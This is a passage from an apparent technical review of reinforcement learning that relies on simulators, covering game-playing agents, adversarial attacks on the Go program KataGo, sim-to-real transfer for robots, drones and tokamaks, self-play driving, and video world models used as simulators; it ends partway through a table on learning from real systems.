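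OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts written by the engineers decided which items to buy. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, while 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. A network doesn't need to practise every pairing, since much of what it learns about a hero carries over from one pairing to another, but OpenAI had difficulty when it tried 25 heroes. After several weeks of training, the agent played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players and was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match.

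Even the exact simulator kept changing, because Valve, the company behind Dota 2, released new versions during the project. The team switched to one of them eight days before the match with OG. To keep up with the changes, the engineers modified the trained network about once every two weeks in a way that preserved its skill. Retraining an agent from scratch with the final design took only two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new agent beat the original in over 98% of games. Much of the original computation had gone into finding a design that worked. Berner and colleagues point out that they couldn't have started with the second run, because they designed it using what they learned from the first.

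Adding hardware also had diminishing returns. In tests of early training, using eight times as many samples per update, with enough machines to produce them, made learning only about 2.5 times faster.

### StarCraft II

DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II at about the same time. In this strategy game, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army, and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. AlphaStar reached professional level. Berner and colleagues compare its design with that of their own system.

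AlphaStar's agents started from recordings of human games, so human players had already done some of the exploration. An agent that acts at random in StarCraft is unlikely to build a working economy, let alone follow a coherent strategy, and imitation gives it a far better starting point. Later in training, the agents also received statistics from human replays, such as the order in which players constructed their buildings.

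The agents then trained in a league, where some agents specialised in beating particular groups of others. This addresses a weakness of ordinary self-play. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent that only plays its latest copy can cycle through the three forever, winning more often against its last version without becoming harder to beat. Specialists that look for weaknesses ensure that agents still face the old threats. OpenAI Five's games against its earlier versions served a similar purpose more simply.

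AlphaStar also trained with information that only a simulator provides. The part of its network that predicted the result had access to the whole map, including what the opponent had hidden. The part that chose actions didn't use this information, so the agent could play real matches without it. Access to the whole map made the predictions more accurate, which made the learning signal less noisy. Berner and colleagues considered the technique promising for Dota 2.

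AlphaStar therefore didn't learn from simulation alone. Human games were unnecessary for Go, where AlphaGo Zero took less than 24 hours to overtake a network trained on them, but they may still be necessary for StarCraft.

### Cheaper training in Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is the most useful case for separating the effect of simulation from that of algorithms, because two groups worked on it a few years apart. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways and can't see the rank of an opponent's piece until it fights.

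DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play and reached the top three in the all-time ranking on Gravon, a large Stratego website (Perolat and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). The best human players remained stronger. A small, mostly academic group later built Ataraxos, which won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Niemeijer played the games over three weeks, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win.

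Training took one week on 16 GPUs and cost a few thousand dollars. It used 163 million games, or 208 billion steps. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training cost 500 times as much and used 30 times as many games.

These two ratios roughly divide the credit between better learning and cheaper games. Ataraxos needed 30 times fewer games, and each game cost about 17 times less (500 divided by 30). The games were cheaper partly because of a faster simulator, but also because of newer chips and a training method that skipped most of the moves. The reduction in the number of games came from better learning, and it understates the improvement because Ataraxos also became the stronger player. Better learning thus accounts for at least half of the saving in multiplicative terms, much like Dorner's split for Atari.

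The main change in learning concerned bluffing. A bluff works only if the player doesn't do it too often, so the value of a move depends on what the player would have done with other pieces. In such games, self-play easily cycles through the same strategies. Ataraxos counters this by penalizing policies that stray too far from choosing moves at random. It starts with a strong penalty and large changes to the policy, then reduces both together. DeepMind had an exact simulator of Stratego and a budget in the millions, so a lack of practice probably wasn't what held DeepNash back.

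The simulator still made the project affordable for a university group. Sokota and colleagues wrote their own to run on GPUs and designed it for about ten million moves a second. It can also restart a game from any position, which the program needs for looking ahead. Before each move in the match, Ataraxos guessed the hidden pieces many times and played 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, in about 1.3 seconds total. The guesses came from a separate network trained on self-play games, where the simulator contains the identity of every hidden piece.

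A second example is Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four GPUs, with a reward based only on winning or losing. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

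| System | Game | Practice | Main training hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games | 5,064 TPUs | 34 hours |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 45,000 years of play | up to 2,976 GPUs and 172,800 processor cores | 180 days |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 163 million games | 16 GPUs | 7 days |
| Generals.io agent | Generals.io | 260 billion steps | 4 GPUs | 7 days |

The table shows that superhuman play no longer always takes thousands of processors. It doesn't measure a single trend, because the chips come from different generations and the games differ in difficulty.

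Simulation takes up little of the training time in the two recent projects. Straka and colleagues' simulator produces over 40 million frames a second on one GPU. The table's figure of 260 billion steps comes from the project's web page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. One GPU could simulate that many steps in under two hours if each step is one frame. At its intended speed, the Stratego simulator could run all of Ataraxos's practice in about six hours. Each project must have spent nearly all of its week running and training the networks, so even an infinitely fast simulator would have saved very little time. For OpenAI Five, it would have saved almost a third of the money.

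### Games that fast simulators did not solve

The successes so far have been in games that have two players as well as an exact simulator, so the program can train against a copy of itself. Even a player that moves at random wins about half of these games, which gives it a reward to learn from at the start. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games close. Single-player games don't guarantee early wins or supply an opponent of matching skill.

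*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, is the standard example. The player gets no points until they have climbed ladders, jumped gaps, avoided a skull and collected a key. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key. The Atari emulator is exact and fast, but speed helps little when the difficulty grows exponentially. For the two-button lock described earlier, one emulator running at 6,000 steps a second would get through the two million random presses needed for 20 positions in six minutes. For 60 positions, a thousand such emulators would need around 12,000 years, while an agent that remembers what it has tried would need at most 1,890 presses.

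Go-Explore supplied the missing memory by keeping a list of the distinct situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the emulator to that exact point, explores from there, and adds any new situations to the list. The agent doesn't have to repeat the whole route each time, so it can find a long chain of unlikely steps through a series of short searches. In a later stage, it trains a network to follow the best route it has found, even under random disturbances.

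The dispute over whether this was cheating concerned the restoring step. AlphaZero's search relies on much the same ability, since it returns to the current position hundreds of times before every move. Jiang notes in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* that some researchers who work only on simulated problems still reject resets because they don't feel right. The Go-Explore team later suggested ways to apply the method where resets aren't available. The emulator's speed had not been enough, and the gain came from an algorithm that used the emulator's ability to restore earlier states.

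NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters, is harder still. It runs fast, but it generates a new dungeon for every game, and a single death ends the attempt. A full game can take tens of thousands of steps, and human players usually learn its many obscure rules from guides. In a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, programs with hand-written rules outscored those that relied on neural networks, and no entry finished the game. Fast simulation lets an agent play millions of games, but the agent may still learn little about the later levels if it never survives long enough to reach them.

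### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Self-play can produce a superhuman program that still has large gaps in its play. KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human, was trained by a method similar to AlphaZero's. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to defeat it. Their program gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it because KataGo does not respond to the threat.

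The attack works even when KataGo uses ten million simulations per move, far more than the 800 that AlphaZero used in training. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to use it without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. The weakness is therefore not limited to KataGo, and more search doesn't reliably remove it.

The rules of Go were exact, so simulator error can't be responsible. More likely, the program rarely met such rings while playing against itself and never learned to judge them. The program can judge ordinary positions very well and still be badly wrong about positions that only an unusual opponent would create. Playing more games against itself mostly produces more of the ordinary positions.

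KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. After further training, an attacker won 65% of games against the defended version of December 2023, which used 4,096 simulations per move. The developer added examples of that attack too. Another retrained attacker then won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, which used 65,536 simulations per move. Both rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the defence made attacks harder, but did not remove the weakness. The rings in the new attacks differ in shape from the old ones, and people find all of them easy to handle.

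Simulation that takes little compute also helps an attacker, since a program looking for weaknesses can play huge numbers of games too. The results also narrow what "superhuman" means in this record. Ataraxos withstood 20 games against a champion who was trying to find its weaknesses, and 29 human teams beat OpenAI Five at least once in four days. Neither test is as severe as playing an opponent that trains against a fixed copy of the program.

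### What can be learned from problems chosen for their simulators

Researchers chose some of these games for their difficulty, as OpenAI did with Dota 2, but nearly all the candidates were already programs or had rules that a programmer could write down. The record can therefore show that deep reinforcement learning often succeeds with an exact simulator, but it has no comparison group to show how much worse the method would have done without one.

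The record in games is better evidence about factors other than the simulator. The rules of each game barely change, so they can't explain why a later program beats an earlier one. A more accurate simulator therefore can't account for the thirtyfold drop in training games between DeepNash and Ataraxos, or for the gains from AlphaGo Zero's network design. The failures occurred despite exact rules and fast simulation, so they point to other things an agent needs, such as early rewards, a way to explore, and opponents that expose its mistakes.

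The Generals.io project, which began as a master's thesis, comes closest to an experiment on simulation speed. It made its simulator 10,000 times faster. An agent that needs 260 billion steps would have been impractical to train at the old speed. But the project also improved its training method, and it didn't test the final method with only as many steps as the old simulator could have run.

Both large projects limit the kinds of problems to which their results should extend. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any zero-sum contest between two teams that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Sokota and colleagues say their approach suits problems for which a fast and accurate simulator can be built. Jiang works on problems for which he sees no prospect of such a simulator, and he writes that successes are scarcest there. He also describes the community working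 on these problems as relatively small, which may partly explain the scarcity.

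## Robots, vehicles and reactors trained in approximate simulators

A simulator of a physical machine always has errors, so a policy trained in one must later work under slightly different conditions. Engineers measure the machine to reduce the errors, and train the policy to tolerate the ones that remain. Some policies have worked on real machines after less than an hour of simulated training, while others still failed most of the time after months.

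### Fitting the simulator to the machine

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe a five-fingered hand at OpenAI whose policy learned only in simulation. The team first fitted the simulated hand to the real one. They sent the same commands to both while the fingers moved freely, and recorded the joint positions, which visibly differed. They then looked for the simulator settings λ that minimized the typical difference,

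$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(q_t-\hat q_t(\lambda)\big)^2}$$

where $q_t$ is a real joint's position at time $t$ and $\hat q_t(\lambda)$ is the simulated one. One mismatch came from the structure of the model. The old simulator bent the two outer joints of each finger by about the same amount, but on the real hand, as on a human one, one bends before the other. The team added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce this. Together, these corrections improved performance significantly. They could not calibrate the grip on an object, though, because the fingers had touched nothing.

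Some parts, such as ANYmal's motors, which drive its joints through springs, are easier to model from data than with equations. Rudin and colleagues modeled these motors with a neural network that converts the policy's target positions into torques, which the physics engine then converts into motion. The network has a memory of the recent past, so its only inputs are current measurements. It takes almost the same time to run for thousands of robots as for a few, so the added fidelity barely slows the simulation. However, it models only one kind of motor, and the team had to remove it when they trained a different robot.

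### Training on many versions of the simulator

Nobody can measure the friction of every floor a robot will cross. Domain randomization deals with this by training one policy for a whole range of possible worlds. If λ stands for the simulator's settings, $P$ for the distribution from which they are drawn, and $V_\lambda(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π under those settings, training tries to find

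$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim P}\big[V_\lambda(\pi)\big]$$

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Choose the uncertain settings, such as friction, mass and sensor noise, and give each a range.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a random value for each setting.
3. Run the policy in that version of the simulator without telling it the values.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy to raise its average return over all the versions.
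5. Repeat until the policy stops improving, then run it on the real machine.

For ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues drew the ground's friction coefficient from between 0.5 and 1.25. They also added noise to the sensor readings, basing the amount on measurements from the real robot, and gave each simulated robot a random push every ten seconds.

Randomization can matter even more for cameras. OpenAI trained a separate network to estimate the cube's position and orientation from rendered images. Without randomized images, its orientation estimates were off by 4° in simulation but 129° on real photographs, no better than random guesses, which would be off by about 126° on average. With randomized images, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

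Wide ranges are more likely to cover the real world, but they also make the task harder, and in OpenAI's tests policies took longer to learn from scratch as the ranges grew. Akkaya and colleagues therefore developed automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Training starts in a single simulator fitted to the real hand. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one property, such as the cube's mass, to an edge of its current range and draws the others at random. It then moves that edge outwards if the policy does well enough there, or inwards if the policy does badly. By the end of training on the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

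No single way of moving the fingers suits all these worlds, so the policy has a memory that lets it adjust during an attempt. In simulated tests, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to turn the cube onto a new side the first time and about 4 seconds after practice. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, the next turn took longer again. They could also use the memory's contents to predict, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

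The team measured the effect on the real hand with a simpler task, turning a block to a series of orientations. An attempt ended when the hand reached 50 successes, dropped the block, or took too long. The results for the real hand are averages over ten attempts.

| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
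| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day policies had the same network, training settings and amount of computing time, so the difference between them comes from the choice of simulated worlds. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the manually chosen ranges, which came from an earlier project and had not been retuned after changes to the robot hand. The simulated test used the same ranges that this policy had trained on, so its high score there was a poor guide to its performance on the real hand.

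### The Rubik's Cube

Existing software worked out the moves for the cube, and the policy only had to carry them out. The researchers had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. The test sequence required 26 face turns and 17 turns of the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten attempts and all of it in two. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the full sequence could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

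That policy had practised for most of 13,000 simulated years, over several months, on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 processor cores. After 14 days on a quarter of the usual hardware, training with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 successful turns on the cube, compared with 1.8 for hand-chosen ranges. The longest run averaged 26.8. More simulation and a better way of choosing what to simulate both contributed, but the results don't show how much either would have achieved alone.

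### Legged robots

ANYmal's policy needed no retraining after its 20 minutes of training in simulation. The real robot walked up and down stairs and over obstacles, though Rudin and colleagues showed this on video and did not count successes. The legs were apparently simulated well enough, but the robot was less reliable than in simulation, mostly at high speed, because its map of the ground, built from laser scans, was inaccurate. The team therefore limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

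Legged robots had crossed difficult terrain before simulation became this fast. Rudin and colleagues list three earlier projects in which training a robot to use information about the terrain took 82, 88 and 120 hours. They praise the 120-hour policy for its "outstanding robustness" and suggest combining its method with theirs. Massively parallel simulation made each training run hundreds of times shorter, so a team could find out the same day whether a new reward removed a dragging leg.

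Researchers have since applied the same approach to humanoids. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes simulation as a standard tool for humanoid control, and names friction, motors, flexible parts and delays as the main sources of mismatch with real robots. The paper is about predicting whether a moving robot can still stop safely. Each simulated stop starts from a state recorded on the real robot, so the simulator's errors can build up only during the stop.

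One policy can now control many humanoids. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) applied domain randomization to the robot's whole body by training a controller on randomly generated bodies. The researchers tested it in simulation on twelve commercial and research robots that were not used in training. They also ran a single walking policy on several real robots.

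For humanoids, the evidence from real robots is less exact than the evidence from simulation. *FRoM-W1* (2026) presents a system that turns written instructions into movement, and reports that half-squats and fast running often made the real robot unstable even when they worked in simulation. *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares methods numerically only in simulation and uses the real robot only to show that the system runs. This is a reasonable way to compare methods fairly, but it leaves the size of the sim-to-real gap unknown.

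### Correcting a simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Domain randomization prepares a policy for many possible environments, but if the policy will be used in only one, engineers can measure the simulator's errors for that environment and retrain the policy. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* with Swift, a drone that races through a course of seven gates using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

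Swift's policy chooses the total thrust and rotation rates, and an ordinary flight controller converts these into motor commands. The simulator reproduced the controller's commands to within 1%. It also modelled the battery's voltage and used flight data from the track to estimate aerodynamic forces, which are hard to calculate from first principles. The first policy trained for 100 million steps in 50 minutes, with only 100 simulated drones flying in parallel.

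The team then flew this policy around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. They used the recordings to correct the simulator in two ways. First, they built a statistical model of the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, speed and orientation. These errors varied from flight to flight, so the simulator drew a new random set of plausible errors for each flight. Second, for any simulated situation, the program found the five most similar moments in the recordings and used them to estimate and correct the error in the simulator's acceleration. After another 20 million training steps in the corrected simulator, the policy was ready to race. Repeating the procedure made almost no difference.

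Swift raced three human champions, each of whom had practised on the track for a week. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower.

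Swift and the human pilots did not compete on quite equal terms. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and could sense its own acceleration, but its camera was slower than theirs. It also had not been trained to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its perception system fail.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared their method with domain randomization, but only in simulation. Swift's policy could complete a lap with realistic flight dynamics or realistic sensor errors, while a policy trained with domain randomization could not. Swift had an advantage because the simulated sensor errors came from the same model it had trained on. With access to that model, the rival methods got further around the track, but only Swift finished reliably. The result is convincing for one drone on one known track, but a robot that must work in unfamiliar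 buildings has no single set of errors to measure in advance.

### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped nuclear fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to keep hot plasma away from its walls. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a single policy to command all the control coils. The review *Plasma Control* describes the procedure. Researchers specify the plasma's desired position, current and shape. The learning algorithm collects data from a simulator and finds a policy that meets these targets, and a compiler then turns the policy into a program fast enough for real-time control. The controllers produced conventional and unusual plasma shapes, and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

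The task suits simulation because the effect of magnetic coils on a plasma follows well-known physical laws and the reward can be computed from the plasma's shape. Later work addressed other parts of the problem. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) addressed a disturbance in the magnetic field that can end an experiment early. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) learned a model of how a plasma behaves during shutdown, then tested their predictions on a Swiss tokamak. Such a model can replace equations that are too slow or incomplete, but it needs data from earlier experiments.

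### Why walking transferred before dexterous manipulation

The three robots needed very different amounts of practice. The table's figure for the hand assumes 12.5 actions per second, the rate at which its policy ran.

| System | Simulated practice | Training time | Result on the real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | 147 million steps | 20 minutes | Climbed stairs at reduced speed |
| Swift | 120 million steps | 50 minutes, plus fine-tuning | Won 15 of 25 races |
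| Rubik's Cube hand | about 5 trillion steps | several months | Completed 2 of 10 full sequences |

The hand practised about 35,000 times as much as ANYmal and was still unreliable. Its total includes months in which the team kept changing the simulator and the network, so a single run from scratch with the final design might have needed much less practice, as it did for OpenAI's Dota 2 agent. The difference is too large for those changes alone to explain.

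Contact is probably the main reason. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, so Rudin and colleagues could ignore contact at most other points. A Rubik's Cube has 26 outer pieces that press on each other while several fingers press on them. The simulated cube had 66 degrees of freedom. It jammed too easily when its edges were perfectly sharp, and Akkaya and colleagues had to bevel them by 1.4 millimetres before the faces would turn properly. Small errors in an object's shape can therefore change whether an action is possible in simulation.

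Force is also hard to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists touch sensors, motors and contact physics as areas where simulated hands still differ from real ones. The hand in that paper has no torque sensors, so its controller has to estimate torque from the electric current in the motors. A small error in friction can determine whether a held object slips. Soft objects add to the problem because they change shape under force.

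Mistakes are also harder to undo for a robot hand than for a walking robot. Dropping a cube ends the attempt, so an error in the simulator's friction comes closer to the worst case of the simulation lemma.

OpenAI tested the effect of sensing directly. Fingers hide much of the cube from the cameras, so most experiments used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the same policy got those angles from cameras instead, its average fell from 26.8 successful turns to 12.8, and it never completed the full sequence. A walking robot gets most of the information it needs from sensors in its own body, but ANYmal's trouble with its map shows that walking robots can also have sensing problems.

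Finally, manipulation involves more varied scenes than walking. For ANYmal, a staircase and a pile of rubble are both sets of ground heights, which a program can generate by the thousand. A kitchen contains drawers, bottles, cloths and food, and somebody has to model how each of them moves. Each household task also needs its own definition of success, whereas a reward for following the commanded speed covers all of walking.

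### Manipulation in 2026

Recent systems transfer much better, at least on the tasks their developers chose. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) to assess how realistic the simulation is, and adjusts its randomization automatically. It also adds touch sensing. It averaged 78.2% success over six real-world tasks without real-world demonstrations. The paper also reports how much performance each training method lost when moved from simulation to the real robot.

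| Training | Picking and placing: simulated, real | Stacking: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 93.2%, 71.5% | 88.5%, 58.3% |
| Automatic randomization | 94.1%, 78.2% | 85.3%, 65.1% |
| DexSim2Real | 96.8%, 92.3% | 93.1%, 85.7% |

All three methods did well in simulation, so their simulated scores would have shown little of the difference between them. The remaining failures matter for practical use. If its failures were independent, a robot that succeeds at 78% of tasks would complete ten in a row less than 10% of the time.

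The basic recipe has changed little since 2019. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which learns to handle objects from a single human demonstration, randomizes mass and friction and trains the policy with delayed, noisy estimates of each object's position. As with OpenAI's hand, a second network, used only in training, receives the simulator's exact state. At deployment, a conventional controller enforces speed limits and prevents collisions, and the researchers can change these limits without retraining. In one real test, it prevented damage to the hardware.

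Another approach is to learn reusable skills in simulation and use a foundation model for planning. In *Skill2Real*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a library of such skills, which an agent combines into longer programs that include ways to recover from failure. On a real robot arm, the agent's average success rate over four tasks was 27.5% without the library and 78.75% with it. The foundation model was the same both times, so the gain came from the skills learned in simulation.

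Touching people remains difficult for robots. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), a robot learned in simulation to help a person stand up from a chair. In a preliminary real test, its arms moved towards the right place but did not reliably reach the height needed. The researchers retrained the policy on five real demonstrations totalling six and a half minutes, using less than 5% as many updates as in simulation. The retrained robot helped a participant who had not appeared in the training data. This demonstration with one person gives no success rate, but it suggests that simulation can bring a policy close enough to the right behaviour for a few minutes of real data to make a difference.

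### Driving among simulated people

A car's motion is easier to simulate than a hand's grip, but a driving simulator also needs other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the policy, and drivers that follow hand-written rules behave too simply. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by having one policy control every road user. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 small worlds in parallel on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each.

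If every road user behaved in the same way, the policy would learn to rely on that behaviour, so GIGAFLOW gives each one a random vehicle type and random weights for the parts of its reward, such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run traffic lights, and a few drive against traffic. The policy receives the settings of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to handle all of these behaviours.

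A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the stated price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000. Much of the driving is uneventful, so the algorithm discards up to 80% of the samples and keeps those where an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

Without further training, the policy beat the best specialized systems on three established simulated driving benchmarks. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, the scene began with a collision or another car swerved into the policy's car. In a separate test, the policy drove an average of three million kilometres between incidents.

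These results are weaker evidence about real traffic than they may seem. The three-million-kilometre figure comes from self-play, so all the other drivers had learned the same habits. The benchmarks often used maps of real cities, but rules controlled the other cars. In self-play, drivers can also settle on habits that work only among themselves, such as who goes first at a narrow gap. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. KataGo had a similar weakness against an opponent unlike those in its training.

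Later papers point to other gaps. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps. *Pictura* (2026) objects that GIGAFLOW's agents receive lists of nearby objects and their positions, which few if any real sensors can supply directly. Rendering realistic camera images would fix this but slow the simulator, so *Pictura* draws only a simplified view of lanes and boxes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also looks for a compromise between speed and realistic images. As a step toward driving in Tartu, Estonia, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with open software but did not match its performance.

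A little human data might make the simulated drivers more like real ones. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested this in simulation, among cars that follow rules. With 100 training maps, the policy's at-fault collision rate was 28.9% without human data, 16.8% with 30 minutes of it and 21.8% with three hours. More varied roads had a larger effect. With 10,000 maps and no human data, the rate fell to 3.2%. But a test among rule-following cars can't measure whether people would find the policy's driving predictable, so it may miss much of the benefit of human data.

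### Video models as simulators

World models like those of the Atari agents can also replace a programmed simulator of a robot or a car. Trained on video, they can learn how cluttered rooms look and how cloth moves without anyone modeling either by hand. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can explore, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has adapted it to simulate driving. Other developers combine learned and programmed simulators. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, which generates a car's sensor data while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

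For robots, the best evidence concerns testing policies that already exist. A test starts from a real camera image. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next frames, and the policy chooses again on the basis of those frames. At the end, a person or another model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures the agreement between the model and reality by

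$$\rho=\operatorname{Corr}\big(S^{\text{real}}(\pi),\,S^{\text{wm}}(\pi)\big)$$

where $S^{\text{real}}(\pi)$ is a policy's success rate on the real robot and $S^{\text{wm}}(\pi)$ is its rate in the world model.

Reported correlations between simulated and real results are high. *PlayWorld* (2026) found 0.88 across a varied set of policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. When one correlation combines results from several tasks, part of the agreement may arise because the same tasks are harder in both the model and reality, which doesn't help in choosing between policies.

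The highest figure, 0.983, comes from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in 90 sessions each. The model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to a generated frame. Those actions appear to have come from the real runs, in which case the test depended on the trials that the model is meant to replace.

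Correlation also ignores a constant error. If three policies succeed 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in reality and 60%, 70% and 80% in the model, the correlation is perfect. World models tend to overestimate success in this way. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier than they were, although the comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed a task as completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Under the trend it reports for those models, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s own model largely removed the bias, but the paper took its true success rates from a physics simulator, so the error relative to reality could be larger.

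One likely cause is that robot recordings mostly show successful attempts, which gives a model few examples of failure. *PlayWorld* trained on a robot's undirected play instead. Errors also build up over long sequences, because the model bases each new frame on frames it generated itself. If a cup shifts slightly in one frame, it is in the wrong place in all the later ones, and the policy reacts to the wrong scene.

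Many video models improve each image in several passes, and using fewer passes makes them faster but can make them less accurate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested five models on three robot policies. With two passes, the models trained just to reproduce images ranked the Octo policy above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. Two models trained to make their internal representations predictable over time kept the right order.

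A video model that evaluates a few known policies correctly may still misjudge new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that this can happen when a policy reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images. Training a policy inside the model makes such errors more likely, because training also rewards grasps that succeed only in the generated video.

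## Learning on real systems with slow or costly feedback

An agent that trains on the real system it will later control has no simulator errors to exploit, but it loses most of the benefits of a simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that recur in working systems such as robots, data centres and online services. Most of them either reduce the number of samples an agent can collect or increase the number it needs.

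### How real systems use up samples

The most obvious difficulty is limited data. There is often only one copy of the system, so the agent can't practise on thousands at once, and its decisions may be hours or months apart. People also rely on the system while the agent is learning, so the agent has to perform reasonably well from the start. It therefore tries few unusual actions, and it can learn little from ordinary ones even when the record is long.

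Operators avoid dangerous situations, so their logs contain few examples of what the agent must learn to avoid. Often nobody has written down the safety limits either. The system also changes as pumps wear out and sensors drift, which makes old samples less useful.

Unclear rewards also use up samples. A robot's owner may want speed, low energy use and little wear without knowing in advance how to weigh them. Designers who find they chose the wrong reward can retrain in a simulator within minutes, but on real equipment they may have to collect new data. Owners who care about the worst case as well as the average also need enough trials to observe rare failures.

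*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured how delays affect two strong algorithms on four simulated tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. Delaying the agent's actions or observations by up to 20 steps lowered its scores. Delaying rewards did less harm, and on most tasks scores fell significantly only when the delay approached 100 steps. The humanoid's scores fell at shorter delays, probably because it is harder to tell which of its many movements earned the reward.

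Those delays are measured in steps. In clock time, a product recommendation system may not receive feedback on whether a customer liked a product for weeks, and it has to keep making recommendations in the meantime.

The researchers deliberately gave an easy simulation some of the restrictions of real systems, which makes it a good example of what Jiang calls a crude simulator. When they combined several restrictions, both algorithms failed quickly, even though each was mild.

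Resets, though not on the list of nine, matter a great deal for real robots because a person or machine has to put everything back, sometimes after every attempt.

### How many attempts fit in a year

The time each attempt takes largely determines which methods are practical. The table assumes one copy of the system running day and night. The 30,000 episodes are the number Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave each algorithm on each simulated task. The 3,200 trials are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 55% one.

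| Time per attempt | Attempts in a year | Time for 30,000 episodes | Time for 3,200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
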